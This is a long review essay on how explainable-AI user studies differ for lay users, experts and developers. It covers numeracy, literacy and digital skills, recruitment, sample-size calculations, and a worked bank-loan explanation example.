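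In 2021, Suresh and colleagues proposed a finer scheme that separates the kind of knowledge a person has (formal, practical or personal) from the context it concerns (machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting). Under this scheme, a refused loan applicant may know nothing about machine learning and little about banking but still have personal knowledge that the bank lacks, such as why she missed a payment in March. Even a loan officer with a doctorate in statistics would have to ask her for the reason. An explanation that mentions the missed payment lets her use what she knows to contest the decision.

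*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* proposes that every study separately report its participants' expertise in the domain, in AI and in data analysis. Most studies omit at least one of these, and most that measure knowledge only ask participants how much they know.

In the study by Truss and colleagues, people who often used XAI tools gained less trust from the added text, but people who often used AI in general gained more. Combining both kinds of experience into a single "AI experience" score could have cancelled out these effects and made experience seem irrelevant.

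### 410 HR managers

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested how much the effects of AI literacy vary within one profession. They recruited 410 human-resources managers in Germany, who count as domain experts because hiring is part of their field. Each manager rated their own AI literacy on 15 items, such as whether they could explain how machine learning works. The managers then saw a dashboard, modelled on a commercial product, that ranked job applicants without explaining the ranking. Finally, they saw a second version that added either the features that mattered most, counterfactuals, or the general criteria for the ranking.

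After each dashboard, the managers rated how trustworthy, clear and useful it was. They also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five statements about it, such as whether the person in second place had more suitable skills. All three additions raised the average ratings, although the gains were not significant among managers with low AI literacy. The number of correct answers followed a different pattern. The table shows the average number correct out of five before and after each addition, with asterisks for statistically significant changes.

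| Explanation added | Low self-rated AI literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Random guessing among the three answers would average 1.67, so most of these scores are poor. The only significant improvement is the jump from 1.98 to 3.35, and Kalff and Simbeck are rightly suspicious of it. Before seeing any explanation, that group scored lower than the other two groups with high AI literacy, though all three should have scored about the same because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. Part of the jump may therefore have occurred because the group's first score was low by chance. However, 3.35 is the highest score in the table, so chance probably doesn't account for the whole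 jump.

The declines also call for caution. Everyone saw the plain dashboard first, and no group saw it twice, so fatigue could have lowered the second score. The two declines among managers with low literacy are barely significant, and with nine comparisons, one or two such results could easily arise by chance. The evidence of harm is most convincing for the ranking criteria, because scores fell at every level of literacy. People may have become more willing to answer "yes" or "no" when the right answer was still "you can't tell".

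In all three groups, the managers who rated their AI literacy highest started with the lowest understanding of the plain dashboard. Kalff and Simbeck interpret this as overconfidence. If they are right, studies that sort participants by self-rated expertise may be sorting them partly by confidence, and their comparisons of "experts" and "novices" could be misleading about both.

### The person who decides and the person decided about

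If a loan officer applies to another bank for a mortgage and that bank turns her down, she needs the same things from an explanation as any other refused applicant, despite her expertise. She would probably find a counterfactual more useful than the list of similar past customers that helps her at work, even though she could understand both equally well.

A lay user's expectations will also differ from an expert's. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) describes a text classification experiment that compared explanations of why the AI gave its output with counterfactual explanations. The first kind suited people when they had expected the output, but neither kind seemed appropriate when they had not. People who apply for a loan usually hope to get it, so both kinds may often disappoint applicants who are refused. The paper compared good and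 bad decisions, high and low stakes, and loans and online advertising, but it did not vary the participants' skill.

Developers' preferences reflect a third role, that of fixing the system. In a study reported in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), machine-learning experts wanted to inspect the steps software had taken to build a model, while participants without that expertise prioritized a simpler model that imitated the whole system. Role and skill are hard to separate here, because the people who can inspect those steps usually have the job of fixing them.

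To separate the effects of expertise from those of people's goals, an experiment would have to randomly assign equally skilled people to act as the officer or the applicant, and give both the same explanation. None of the comparisons described above did this, so researchers may attribute a difference to numeracy or technical knowledge when it comes from what people were trying to do.

### Which results carry over?

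The finding repeated across the most groups is that people can like an explanation without understanding or deciding any better. It appeared among HR managers and among online participants who matched documents. Users of the nurse-scheduling prototype also valued explanations that barely changed their decisions. These separate studies used different explanations, so they don't show that the effect is equally large in each group, but they are a reason not to treat any group's approval as proof that an explanation is useful. AI students and crowd workers also both put misplaced faith in numbers, though only one study has compared the two groups.

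Lay people have not shown the resistance to wrong advice that physicians have. The mushroom experts and the students also used explanations differently, the experts to check the data and the students as a source of knowledge. A study of doctors is therefore a poor basis for claims about how safely patients would use the same system, and vice versa. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) screened for this in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They kept 82 user studies and rejected 18 because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, for example when people with no medical training evaluated a system for predicting breast cancer. They accepted patients as participants for systems meant for patients.

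Many other results can't be compared across groups, partly because researchers ask different groups different questions. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a literature review, found that domain experts were the main group asked whether explanations were helpful, while AI experts were almost absent from studies of transparency.

Showing that a result carries over between lay users and experts is also hard. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, as the comparison of ten novices and ten experts illustrates. Researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference they would regard as negligible, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If they chose 0.3 standard deviations and the two groups were in fact identical, they would need about 190 people in each group, such as 190 patients and 190 doctors, for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger difference.

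## How do numeracy, literacy and technological competence change what a lay-user study finds?

Patients differ from one another as well as from doctors, and their numeracy, literacy and technological competence could all affect how much an explanation helps them. One patient may be an accountant who reads charts at work, while another avoids percentages and relies on a daughter to fill in online forms. If an explanation helps the accountant a lot and the other patient not at all, a study that averages their scores will report a moderate benefit that neither had.

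### One chart and seven ways to misread it

The feature attribution for the refused loan could look like this:

```
Average applicant's score: 60

Income        −25  ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■│
Loan size     −10                 ■■■■■■■■■■│
Credit score  +15                           │■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■

This applicant's score: 40      Needed for approval: 50
```

To read it correctly, the applicant starts from the average score of 60, subtracts 25 and 10, adds 15, and gets 40. She could go wrong in several ways:

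| Misreading | What the chart means |
|---|---|
| "My income cost me 25% of my score." | The bars are in points, and 25% of 60 would be only 15 points. |
| "My score is −20." | The bars add up to −20, but they start from the average applicant's 60. |
| "My credit score is 15." | Her credit score added 15 points. The chart doesn't give the credit score itself. |
| "My credit score is one of the reasons they refused me." | It counted in her favour. |
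| "Loan size is negative, so I should ask for more." | The size of the loan counted against her. The chart doesn't show what another amount would do. |
| "A pay rise will get me 25 points." | The chart doesn't show how the score would respond to a particular rise. |
| "Income matters most for everyone." | It mattered most for her. |

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports some of these mistakes in interviews with nine people who had no formal training in machine learning. The interviews concerned a similar decision, an application for a higher credit card limit. All nine people could tell from a feature attribution which items had mattered most and whether each had helped or hurt. But four also used the size and sign of the bars to judge whether increasing an item would raise or lower the score. One concluded from the negative bars that "their values were low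 and we need to increase them", which would mean that the refused applicant should ask for a larger loan.

The paper also reports an online experiment with 316 people on Prolific, 54 of whom saw a chart of feature attributions with only a brief note about what it showed. When the chart contained the answer to a question, this group answered correctly 68% of the time. When it did not, they chose the correct response, "cannot tell from this explanation", only 29% of the time. Better arithmetic would not necessarily have helped, since someone can add up the bars correctly and still expect them to show what would happen after a pay rise.

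### What explanations require of their readers

Some feature attributions also require multiplication. *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) used tables that calculate each item's contribution by multiplying its difference from the average by a weight. Suppose the average applicant earns £40,000 and asks for £5,000, and the weights are 2.5 points per £1,000 of income and −2 points per £1,000 borrowed. The refused applicant earns £10,000 less than average, so her income contributes −10 × 2.5 = −25. She wants to borrow £5,000 more than average, so the loan contributes 5 × −2 = −10. She has to see that her income lowered her score because it was below average, while the loan did so because it was above average.

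Wang and colleagues wanted to show how the weights for one disease differed from those for another, but noticed that people might see a multiplier of 0.2 as a smaller change than a multiplier of 5, although both change the weight by a factor of five. They changed the display to "5× smaller" and "5× bigger".

Lay users need some grasp of probability to understand uncertainty bands. Suppose the bank reports a score of 40 with a 90% band from 34 to 46. The whole band lies below 50, so the refusal was not a close call. An applicant who is unsure about probabilities might take the 90% for her chance of approval, or assume that 90% of applicants score between 34 and 46.

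Counterfactual explanations require less arithmetic but more careful reading. "If your income had been £45,000 and everything else had stayed the same, we would have approved the loan" describes something that did not happen. The applicant has to understand that the statement isn't a promise about next year, when the bank may have changed its model. If the sentence lists two changes, she also has to notice whether "and" or "or" joins them.

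Evidence is mixed on whether counterfactuals suit lay people, though they are sometimes presented as the obvious choice. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) asked 200 UK participants on Prolific to judge statements about medical predictions as true, false or impossible to infer. When the explanation showed a statement to be true or false, participants were right 68% of the time with a bar chart of feature importance and 53% with a written counterfactual. They also rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand. In the credit card interviews, by contrast, all nine people understood that they would have to make all the changes in a counterfactual together. The two studies used different tasks, and the interviews presented the counterfactual visually, so the results don't show which format is easier in general.

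Giving people more than one counterfactual may help. In the doctoral thesis *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, Bove (2023) tested this on non-experts in a laboratory, using a loan scenario, and found that several counterfactuals were easier to understand than one. But they also take more reading, so the benefit might be smaller for people who read with difficulty.

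Questionnaires require literacy too. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) collected comments from 89 lay people on a draft questionnaire. The most common complaints were long items and difficult vocabulary, so the researchers simplified the wording. If a study skips this step, a participant who understood the explanation but not the question will appear not to have understood the explanation.

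Interactive tools depend on users' technological competence. In the study of medical predictions, participants who forgot what the model did could hover the mouse over a word to reopen the description. In one of the two *Transferable XAI* experiments, hovering over a cell in a grid displayed the calculation behind it. Phones don't support hovering in the same way, and someone who rarely uses a computer may not think to try it. The credit card experiment put the applicant's details, the chart and a chat window on one screen, and only people on desktop computers could take part. That makes the experiment tidier, but many refused applicants would open the bank's message on a phone.

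### How much do adults vary?

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023. On average, 25% of adults scored at Level 1 or below in numeracy; in the United States, 34% did. People at Level 1 can do basic sums with whole numbers or money and find a single piece of information in a chart, but may struggle with a problem that takes several steps, as the loan chart does. About 14% reached the two highest levels, at which people can interpret complex graphs and evaluate statistical claims.

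Literacy results were similar, with 26% at Level 1 or below. Adults at Level 1 can understand short texts and lists with clearly marked information, and those below Level 1 can understand short, simple sentences at most. The counterfactual quoted above has 19 words and a hypothetical condition.

Digital skills vary even more between countries. According to Eurostat, 56% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had at least basic digital skills in 2023, but the share ranged from 28% in Romania to 83% in the Netherlands. These figures are based on what people say they have done recently, such as changing the settings on a device, so they are a rougher measure than the OECD's tests.

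Crowdsourced samples probably include too few people with low numeracy, literacy or technological competence. To take part in a Prolific study, someone has to find the site, open an account and complete tasks on a screen, so people with very low technological competence are largely absent. In the UK sample of 200, 64% had at least a bachelor's degree. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, only about 34% of people aged 16 and over had any higher-education qualification, including those below a bachelor's degree. Of the 200 participants, 37.5% had also taken part in similar XAI studies before, which hardly any refused loan applicants will have done.

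The same sample averaged 2.46 on a four-question test of graph literacy, compared with 2.2 for the Americans in the study that introduced the test. Xuan and colleagues describe the two averages as close. But an average is least representative of people who find charts very difficult, and a sample with a typical average can still include few of them.

Researchers can narrow the range further by screening participants. The two main experiments in *Transferable XAI* used 400 and 222 people who had passed screening questions on whether they understood the task and could use the explanation correctly. Screening makes sense for comparing explanations among people who can use them, but it removes anyone who would have shown that the explanation was too hard.

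### Tests of ability, and what they miss

An objective numeracy test sets problems with right answers. One problem in the widely used Berlin Numeracy Test describes, roughly, a town of 1,000 people, half of whom sing in a choir. There are 100 men in the choir and 300 men outside it. The test-taker has to work out how likely a randomly chosen man is to be in the choir, which is 100 out of 400, or 25%. The test separates people with good numeracy from those with very good numeracy, but many people in the general population get nearly everything wrong, so it is of little use for measuring differences among those with low numeracy. It also doesn't cover negative numbers. A researcher who wants to know whether people can do the arithmetic in the loan chart could ask what is left if you start with 60, lose 25 and gain 15.

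Self-rated scales are quicker and less unpleasant to fill in. The Subjective Numeracy Scale asks people how good they are with fractions and percentages, and whether they prefer numbers or words. The answers therefore reflect people's preferences, and like the HR managers' ratings of their own AI literacy, they may reflect confidence as much as skill.

The four-question Short Graph Literacy scale does have right answers, but it has only five possible scores, so one lucky guess changes a person's score considerably. It also uses ordinary graphs, which a person can read well without knowing that the bars in a feature attribution start from an average applicant.

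Researchers often measure technological competence with the Affinity for Technology Interaction scale, which has nine statements about whether people enjoy exploring technical systems. Because the scale measures interest, an enthusiast who keeps making mistakes may score higher than a bored office worker who can use any interface quickly. Watching whether someone can open a menu and find a figure would measure competence more directly.

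Researchers measure AI literacy with self-rated scales and multiple-choice tests. The tests avoid the problem of people overrating themselves, but they mostly cover general knowledge, such as what training data are or which products use machine learning. Someone could score well and still be unable to interpret a SHAP chart, while an applicant who knows none of this could follow a good counterfactual explanation.

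The Feature Understandability Scale, by Rossberg and colleagues, is a questionnaire for rating the features in an explanation instead of the person. "Income" is easy to understand, but most people wouldn't know what a refusal based on "low character" meant. The researchers had 1,440 people on Prolific rate features such as credit score, debt and cholesterol. Participants rate their agreement with eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones, on a scale from 1 to 5.

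This could help a bank choose which features to mention, but it has two weaknesses. First, Rossberg and colleagues define understanding as being able to explain something adequately to another person, but rating the statements doesn't require explaining anything. A person who thinks a higher debt improves a credit application can strongly agree that they know what debt represents. Second, three of the statements are about whether the feature is important, should be used, and is fair to use. An applicant who understands credit scores perfectly but strongly objects to them would give 5 to the five statements about understanding and 1 to the other three, for an average of 3.5, while someone who mildly agrees with everything would average 4. The two sets form separate factors in the researchers' own analysis, so anyone studying understanding should report them separately.

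### Do these abilities change the results?

The most consistent evidence concerns education, a rough stand-in for any of the three abilities. In the study of medical predictions, each step up a five-step education scale was associated with 0.33 more correct answers out of eight, or about 1.3 more between the bottom and the top. Xuan and colleagues note that Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2019 study of non-experts and a university admissions algorithm. In that experiment, interactive explanations and explanations that showed the algorithm's workings both improved objective understanding, but showing the workings did not make people feel that they understood more.

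The more detailed results are harder to interpret. Among people without a background in science or technology, those with more education understood more of what the explanations stated. Among people with such a background, those with more education understood less, but this group had only 61 people spread across five levels of education. Experience of earlier XAI studies appeared to help in the statistical model, but people with and without it had almost identical average scores, 2.50 and 2.51 out of four.

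The most surprising result was that people with higher graph literacy scores did slightly worse on questions about what the explanations stated (a correlation of −0.20). Graph literacy had no significant relationship with overall scores. One of the four explanations was plain text and another was an equation or a decision tree diagram, which could have diluted a benefit for charts but wouldn't explain a negative correlation. The correlation may be due to chance, or the four questions used may measure graph literacy poorly, but it doesn't support the idea that better chart readers understand explanations better.

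In interviews, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed community health workers in rural India a prototype that predicted jaundice in newborn babies and explained its predictions. The workers struggled to understand the explanations but strongly wanted them included, and thought they would help patients to trust the tool. Few online samples include people like these workers, who have local knowledge but little experience of AI. Because everyone interviewed came from a similar setting, the study can't separate the effects of literacy, numeracy and unfamiliar technology.

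Wang and colleagues also interviewed students while they used the most complicated version of their explanations, a grid for translating one set of health measurements into another. Six of the 11 who used it found the relationships clear, but a nursing student and a public administration student did not understand the grid at all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design "leaves out less mathematically savvy users" and suggest showing or hiding factors instead, so that nobody has to multiply. In the experiments, the new explanations generally improved people's understanding, but that result applies to people with enough numeracy to use them.

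In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) report a null result that looks more encouraging. ELIA is a web tool that displays a language model's internal workings and adds explanations written by another model. Eighteen computer science undergraduates used it and answered nine multiple-choice questions. Those with more experience of language models did not score significantly higher (a correlation of 0.30, p = 0.23), and Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the tool reduced barriers to understanding.

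I would not put much weight on that. With 18 people, a study has 80% power to detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, and the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.7. Novices averaged 95% and experts 100%, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Participants often asked the facilitator for help, and nobody used the tool without the written explanations. A computer science student who is new to language models is also a very unusual novice.

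The credit card experiment is better evidence that support can make up for missing knowledge. Some participants could question a chatbot while they studied two sample charts, and everyone then answered questions about new charts without it. One version of the chatbot said when a question went beyond the chart and why. The full version, the Explanation Navigator, also supplied a different explanation that could answer the question. For feature attributions, the percentages of correct answers were:

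| Help while studying the sample charts | Chart contains the answer | Chart cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brief note only | 68% | 29% |
| Chatbot that explains the chart's limits | 79% | 50% |
| Explanation Navigator | 80% | 66% |

People with the Navigator did better on the questions that the chart could answer, whereas they would have done worse if they had simply learned to say "cannot tell" more often. Extra time may account for part of the gain, since they spent about 16 minutes on the study and people with only a note spent about 10.

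Xuan and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with AI and with applying for credit, but the paper doesn't compare them by numeracy. The Navigator might help people with low numeracy most, because they have the most to gain. It might also help them least, because it replaces some of the arithmetic with typing good questions and reading the replies, which require literacy and technological competence.

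### Why 350 people become 5,600

Numerate people can score higher even if an explanation helps them no more than it helps others, and the same is true of experts compared with lay users. The effect of education described above is only a difference in scores. Detecting a difference in how much the explanation helps, called an interaction, takes far more participants.

In the earlier example, an explanation raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and a study of 350 people has an 80% chance of detecting that effect. If people with high numeracy gain 0.375 and people with low numeracy gain 0.225, the average is still 0.3, and the difference between the groups is 0.15, half the average effect.

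1. In the original study, 175 people see the explanation and 175 do not. The standard error of the difference between them, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one study to another, is √(1/175 + 1/175), or about 0.107. The effect of 0.3 is 2.8 times as large.
2. To study numeracy, the researchers divide the same people into four groups, with an average of 87.5 in each. They subtract the gain among people with low numeracy from the gain among people with high numeracy.
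3. That calculation uses four small averages instead of two large ones, so its standard error is √(4/87.5), or about 0.214. The noise has doubled.
4. The difference they are looking for is 0.15 instead of 0.3, so the signal has halved. It is now only 0.7 times the standard error, a quarter of the original ratio.
5. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. Making the ratio four times larger therefore takes 4² = 16 times as many people, and 350 × 16 = 5,600.

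At the rates in the earlier budget, payments and platform fees would rise from about $2,100 to $33,200. If the researchers recruited only 350 people, they would have about an 11% chance of detecting the difference. An observed difference would also have to be at least 0.42 to be statistically significant, so any significant result in the right direction would exaggerate the true difference almost threefold.

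The figure of 16 holds only if numeracy changes the effect by half. If the explanation raised scores by 0.6 among people with high numeracy and did nothing for the rest, the average effect would still be 0.3, but the difference between the groups would be 0.6, and 350 people would be enough to detect it. Small studies can therefore find large differences between lay users, but not moderate ones.

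The calculation assumes that half the participants have low numeracy. If only a quarter do, the study needs about 7,500 people instead of 5,600, unless the researchers deliberately recruit more people with low numeracy. Even with an even split, a numeracy test that puts one person in five in the wrong group shrinks the apparent difference from 0.15 to 0.09 and raises the number needed to nearly 15,600. Using people's full scores instead of dividing them into high and low wastes less information, but doesn't remove the problem.

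A bank may not need to estimate the interaction if it only wants to know whether people with low numeracy understand its explanation well enough. For example, it could test whether at least 80% of them can say which item counted most against them. Testing 100 of them would give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

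## How does a study of lay users differ in design from a study of experts?

Before the bank tests its explanation, it has to decide whom to recruit, what to ask them to do and how many people it needs. A design that suits refused applicants may be wrong for loan officers or developers. The philosophers Uwe Peters and Mary Carman read 220 XAI user studies from 2012 to 2022 for *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* and found that researchers seldom explain these decisions in their papers.

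### Often counted, seldom interviewed

Peters and Carman judged that 152 of the 220 studies (69%) targeted only lay users. In 107 of those (70%), they found no sign that the researchers had asked participants about a background in AI or computing. Of all 220 papers, 88% gave no reason for their sample size and 68% drew conclusions about people or users in general. A single sweeping sentence was enough to count a paper in the 68%, even if the paper qualified it elsewhere. Similarly, only 34 of the 121 studies (28%) in the 2025 survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* reported what participants knew about AI.

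McAreavey and colleagues separated the studies in Peters and Carman's data by method. The last row of this table was calculated by subtraction.

| Method | Studies | Lay users only | Lay users and technical experts | Experts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 126 | 110 (87%) | 7 (6%) | 6 (5%) |
| Qualitative | 27 | 6 (22%) | 2 (7%) | 19 (70%) |
| Both | 67 | 36 (54%) | 10 (15%) | 21 (31%) |

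Researchers often count lay users' ratings and answers but seldom interview them at length about how they interpreted an explanation. The eight qualitative studies that included lay users had a median of 11 participants. McAreavey and colleagues suggest that lay users, though more numerous than experts, may be less willing to accept the demands of qualitative research. Convenience is probably another reason. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), nearly half of the studies it surveyed recruited non-experts through crowdsourcing platforms, which suit short on-screen tasks better than long conversations.

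These figures are compatible with McAreavey and colleagues' claim that lay users are under-represented in XAI, because few XAI papers test anything on people, and even a large majority of user studies is a small part of the field. Peters and Carman also had to classify crowd workers and students as lay users whenever a paper gave no other details about them. Some of those participants may have been programmers, and many had no connection with the decision being explained. An experiment in which 300 crowd workers rate heatmaps of birds adds to the lay total but reveals little about refused applicants. In-depth research with people who have something at stake is much rarer than the 69% suggests.

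### Finding participants

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, show what it takes to find lay users. They interviewed 30 people about the AMS algorithm, which an Austrian company built to sort jobseekers into groups with high, medium or low chances of finding work. The public employment agency piloted the algorithm but never put it into regular use. Five participants were looking for work, and five were domain experts who worked for the agency or similar institutions. Although the researchers recruited in two cafés, a car repair garage and an employment agency's office, 20 of the 30 participants had a university degree.

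For a second study, *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues recruited 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Half discussed the AMS algorithm, and the other half discussed a wristband that detects falls among older people. The researchers approached people at an apartment complex popular with retirees because none of the geriatric-care institutions they contacted would collaborate.

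Researchers who recruit lay users online can at least ask about their background. In the credit card experiment by Xuan and colleagues, 71% of participants reported less than moderate familiarity with AI, and 81% reported the same for applying for a higher credit limit. With two short questions, the researchers could tell that most participants were AI novices and that most had little experience of the decision they were reading about.

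Researchers can check domain experts' qualifications, job titles and years of experience, as *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* recommends, but persuading experts to take part is harder. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* recruited eight people who score sleep recordings, after many others declined because they feared losing their jobs to AI or giving away expert knowledge. Such refusals could bias the results, because if the experts who most distrust AI stay away, those who take part may rate an explanation more favourably than their colleagues would.

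Technical experts are often the easiest to recruit, because XAI researchers work alongside them. But a developer who helped build an explanation method already knows how to read its output and wants it to succeed. A fair test needs developers who do similar work elsewhere.

### Payment and ethics

Payment can affect who takes part. Xuan and colleagues offered $6.10 for a session they expected to last 15 minutes, or $24.40 an hour. In a 2024 study, Schmude and colleagues gave participants €12 in cash but told them about it only afterwards, so that nobody would come just for the money. This probably attracted people interested in the subject, and may have put off those who could not spare most of an hour without pay. Many rejected loan applicants could be in that position, so a study of them should state the payment in advance. Loan officers may care less about a fee than about getting their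 employer's permission to take part during working hours.

The ethical risks also differ. Unemployed people may find it upsetting to discuss an algorithm that grades the unemployed, and some interviews in the 2023 study touched on discrimination and self-harm. Loan applicants might mistake an invented refusal for a judgement on their own finances, or follow the advice in it. The main risk for loan officers is that a manager learns how many mistakes they made, so the bank should see only group results. Developers may reveal faults in their employer's product or details of confidential code.

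### Training, wording and length

Participants should get roughly the help they would have in real life. A refused loan applicant receives a letter, perhaps with a phone number. If researchers first teach her to read a feature attribution, they usefully learn whether people can be taught to do so, but they don't learn whether the letter works. They can check that she understands the study's questions, but should not exclude her for misunderstanding the explanation. Loan officers would normally be trained before using a new system, so a study of them can include training, and a study of developers can provide the software's documentation.

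In the 2023 study, Schmude and colleagues found that the form of an explanation matters to lay people. Everyone saw a flowchart of how the algorithm handled Hannah, a fictional jobseeker. Ten people read comments on it, ten listened to the researcher explain it, and ten used an interactive version. Those who read the comments had the most trouble. One car mechanic said it was "hard for me to understand something like that just by reading it". Participants could not look back at the explanation during the tasks, and those with less education forgot more of it. An applicant can keep her letter, so researchers should let participants keep the explanation unless they want to test memory.

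This is weak evidence that conversation works better than text, because the groups differed in other ways. The people who talked with the researcher were about 50 on average, while those who read the comments were about 33. The conversation group also included three of the five domain experts. Their longer and more personal answers could have come from greater experience of work and unemployment.

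Highly educated professionals can also struggle with XAI methods. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed experts in European data protection law on automated decisions several explanations of a bank's refusal to lend, including SHAP charts, counterfactuals and rules. The experts played the bank's legal consultant. Each explanation came with a short description, but the experts still found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They took part as experts on whether the bank had met its legal duties, and that expertise doesn't require skill in reading SHAP charts.

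Domain experts can help decide what an explanation should contain. For a study of software that predicts where crimes will happen, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, first consulted three expert users and, as a result, added the weather and possible escape routes to the explanations. Similarly, three applicants refused by a bank could tell it which words in its letter they didn't know.

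The length of a session depends on how participants would use the explanation and how much time they can give. An applicant can read one letter and answer questions in fifteen minutes, but an interview about her reasoning may take three times as long. Experts need time to judge many cases but have little to spare. State and colleagues showed each legal expert only three of the four kinds of explanation to avoid overloading them, then held follow-up interviews of about 30 minutes.

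### Tasks and measures

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* describes several ways to test whether people understand a model, and these suit different audiences. In one, participants change the inputs until the output changes, much as a loan applicant might look for a way to get approved. In another, they try to recognise when the model is wrong, which is a central part of a loan officer's job. In a third, they identify which features the model uses, which could help a developer find one it should ignore.

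Lay users may reveal more when they explain something in their own words. Participants in Schmude and colleagues' 2023 study described how the algorithm would treat a particular jobseeker, then explained why it ranked a woman with caring duties differently from a similar man without them. Such an explanation is harder to guess than the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

Asking people to rate their own understanding is a poor substitute for testing it. In the 2024 study, participants questioned the researcher for up to half an hour before voting on whether to adopt the system. Afterwards only one of the 24 said they didn't understand it, although their descriptions of the system varied greatly in detail. One person justified a high rating by mentioning television programmes about AI. Ratings can also depend on when researchers ask for them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*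 cites experiments by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their understanding lower after having to apply it. Explanations will therefore tend to look clearer in a study that collects ratings before the test than in one that collects them afterwards.

Questionnaires should leave room for comments, because experts and lay users notice different problems. In Bobek and colleagues' mushroom study, non-specialists gave practical tips on usability, whereas the experts criticised the data.

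### How many people to test

Online studies of lay users can compare many versions of an explanation. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* divided its lay participants into eight groups and its dermatology specialists into only two. The extra groups let the lay study test both an accurate and an inaccurate model and include people who saw no explanation. But there were only 104 lay participants, an average of 13 per group, so the extra comparisons were imprecise.

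Studies of experts often have too few participants to split into two groups. Of the quantitative healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 51% had 16 participants or fewer. By the formulas given earlier, a study of 16 clinicians in two groups of eight has 80% power only if the difference is at least about 1.4 standard deviations. If all 16 worked both with and without the explanation, and their scores under the two conditions correlated at 0.8, the study would have the same power to detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations.

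Interview studies need a different calculation, because their purpose is usually to discover problems rather than compare averages. If a share *p* of users would have a particular problem, the chance that it comes up at least once in *n* interviews is:

chance of seeing the problem = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The qualitative studies that included lay users had a median of 11 interviews. With that many, researchers have a 91% chance of seeing a problem that affects one person in five, but only a 43% chance of seeing one that affects one in 20. Raising the second figure to 90% would take 45 interviews. The calculation assumes that researchers recruit at random and notice the problem when it occurs, so real studies will usually do worse. None of the 27 qualitative studies in Peters and Carman's review gave any reason for its sample size.

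### Three studies of one loan system

The bank could test its explanations on its three audiences as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Refused applicants | Loan officers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a counterfactual show people what would have changed the decision? | Does a feature attribution help officers notice the AI's mistakes? | Do charts of many predictions help developers find faults? |
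| Participants | 350 people who have recently applied for credit, some recruited through debt advice centres | 36 officers from several lenders | 16 developers of credit models who did not create the charts |
| Screening | Ask about technical background, and exclude nobody for low numeracy | Check role and years of experience | Check experience with similar models |
| Preparation | None beyond the letter | The training the bank would give | Software documentation |
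| Comparison | Half see a counterfactual and half a placebo | Every officer works with and without explanations | Every developer works with and without the charts |
| Task | Read a refusal letter, choose changes that would have led to approval, and decide whether to object | Decide on 80 past applications | Find faults planted in two models |
| Length | 15 minutes, plus a 45-minute interview with 20 people | Two hours, in two sessions | 90 minutes |
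| Payment | Fixed fee, stated in advance | Paid working time | Paid working time |
| Main measure | Correct answers | Correct decisions, especially when the AI is wrong | Faults found and time taken |
| Smallest effect with 80% power | 0.3 standard deviations | 0.3, if scores have a correlation of 0.8 | 0.7, if scores have a correlation of 0.5 |
| Main ethical risk | Mistaking the letter for real advice | Managers seeing individual mistakes | Disclosure of confidential code |
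| Results apply to | Similar applicants reading similar letters | Officers at similar lenders | Developers doing similar work |

The officers' cases need to be chosen carefully. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so it can't tell whether its past refusals were right. The cases could come from loans the bank made before it introduced the AI system, including some that the system would now reject.

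The developers' study can detect only a large effect, but that may be enough, because the bank may not care about a tool that saves developers just a few minutes. If the bank employs only 16 developers, it could also test all of them. The results would then describe the whole team and not just a sample, though other banks' developers might respond differently.

Because the three studies use different explanations and tasks, they can't show whether applicants and officers respond differently to the same explanation.

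### When can crowd workers stand in for experts?

Researchers can reasonably use crowd workers in place of experts to find faults in the instructions, the interface or the questions. Crowd workers can also help test whether a display is readable. If most of them can find the largest bar in a chart, loan officers probably can too, though officers who read such charts every day might succeed even when crowd workers fail.

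When experts stand in for lay users, however, failure is more informative than success. The legal experts' difficulty with the bank's explanations suggests that ordinary customers would struggle too, since they usually have less education and less experience of automated decisions. If the experts had found the explanations easy, customers might still have struggled. Results therefore carry over best when less experienced readers succeed or more experienced readers fail.

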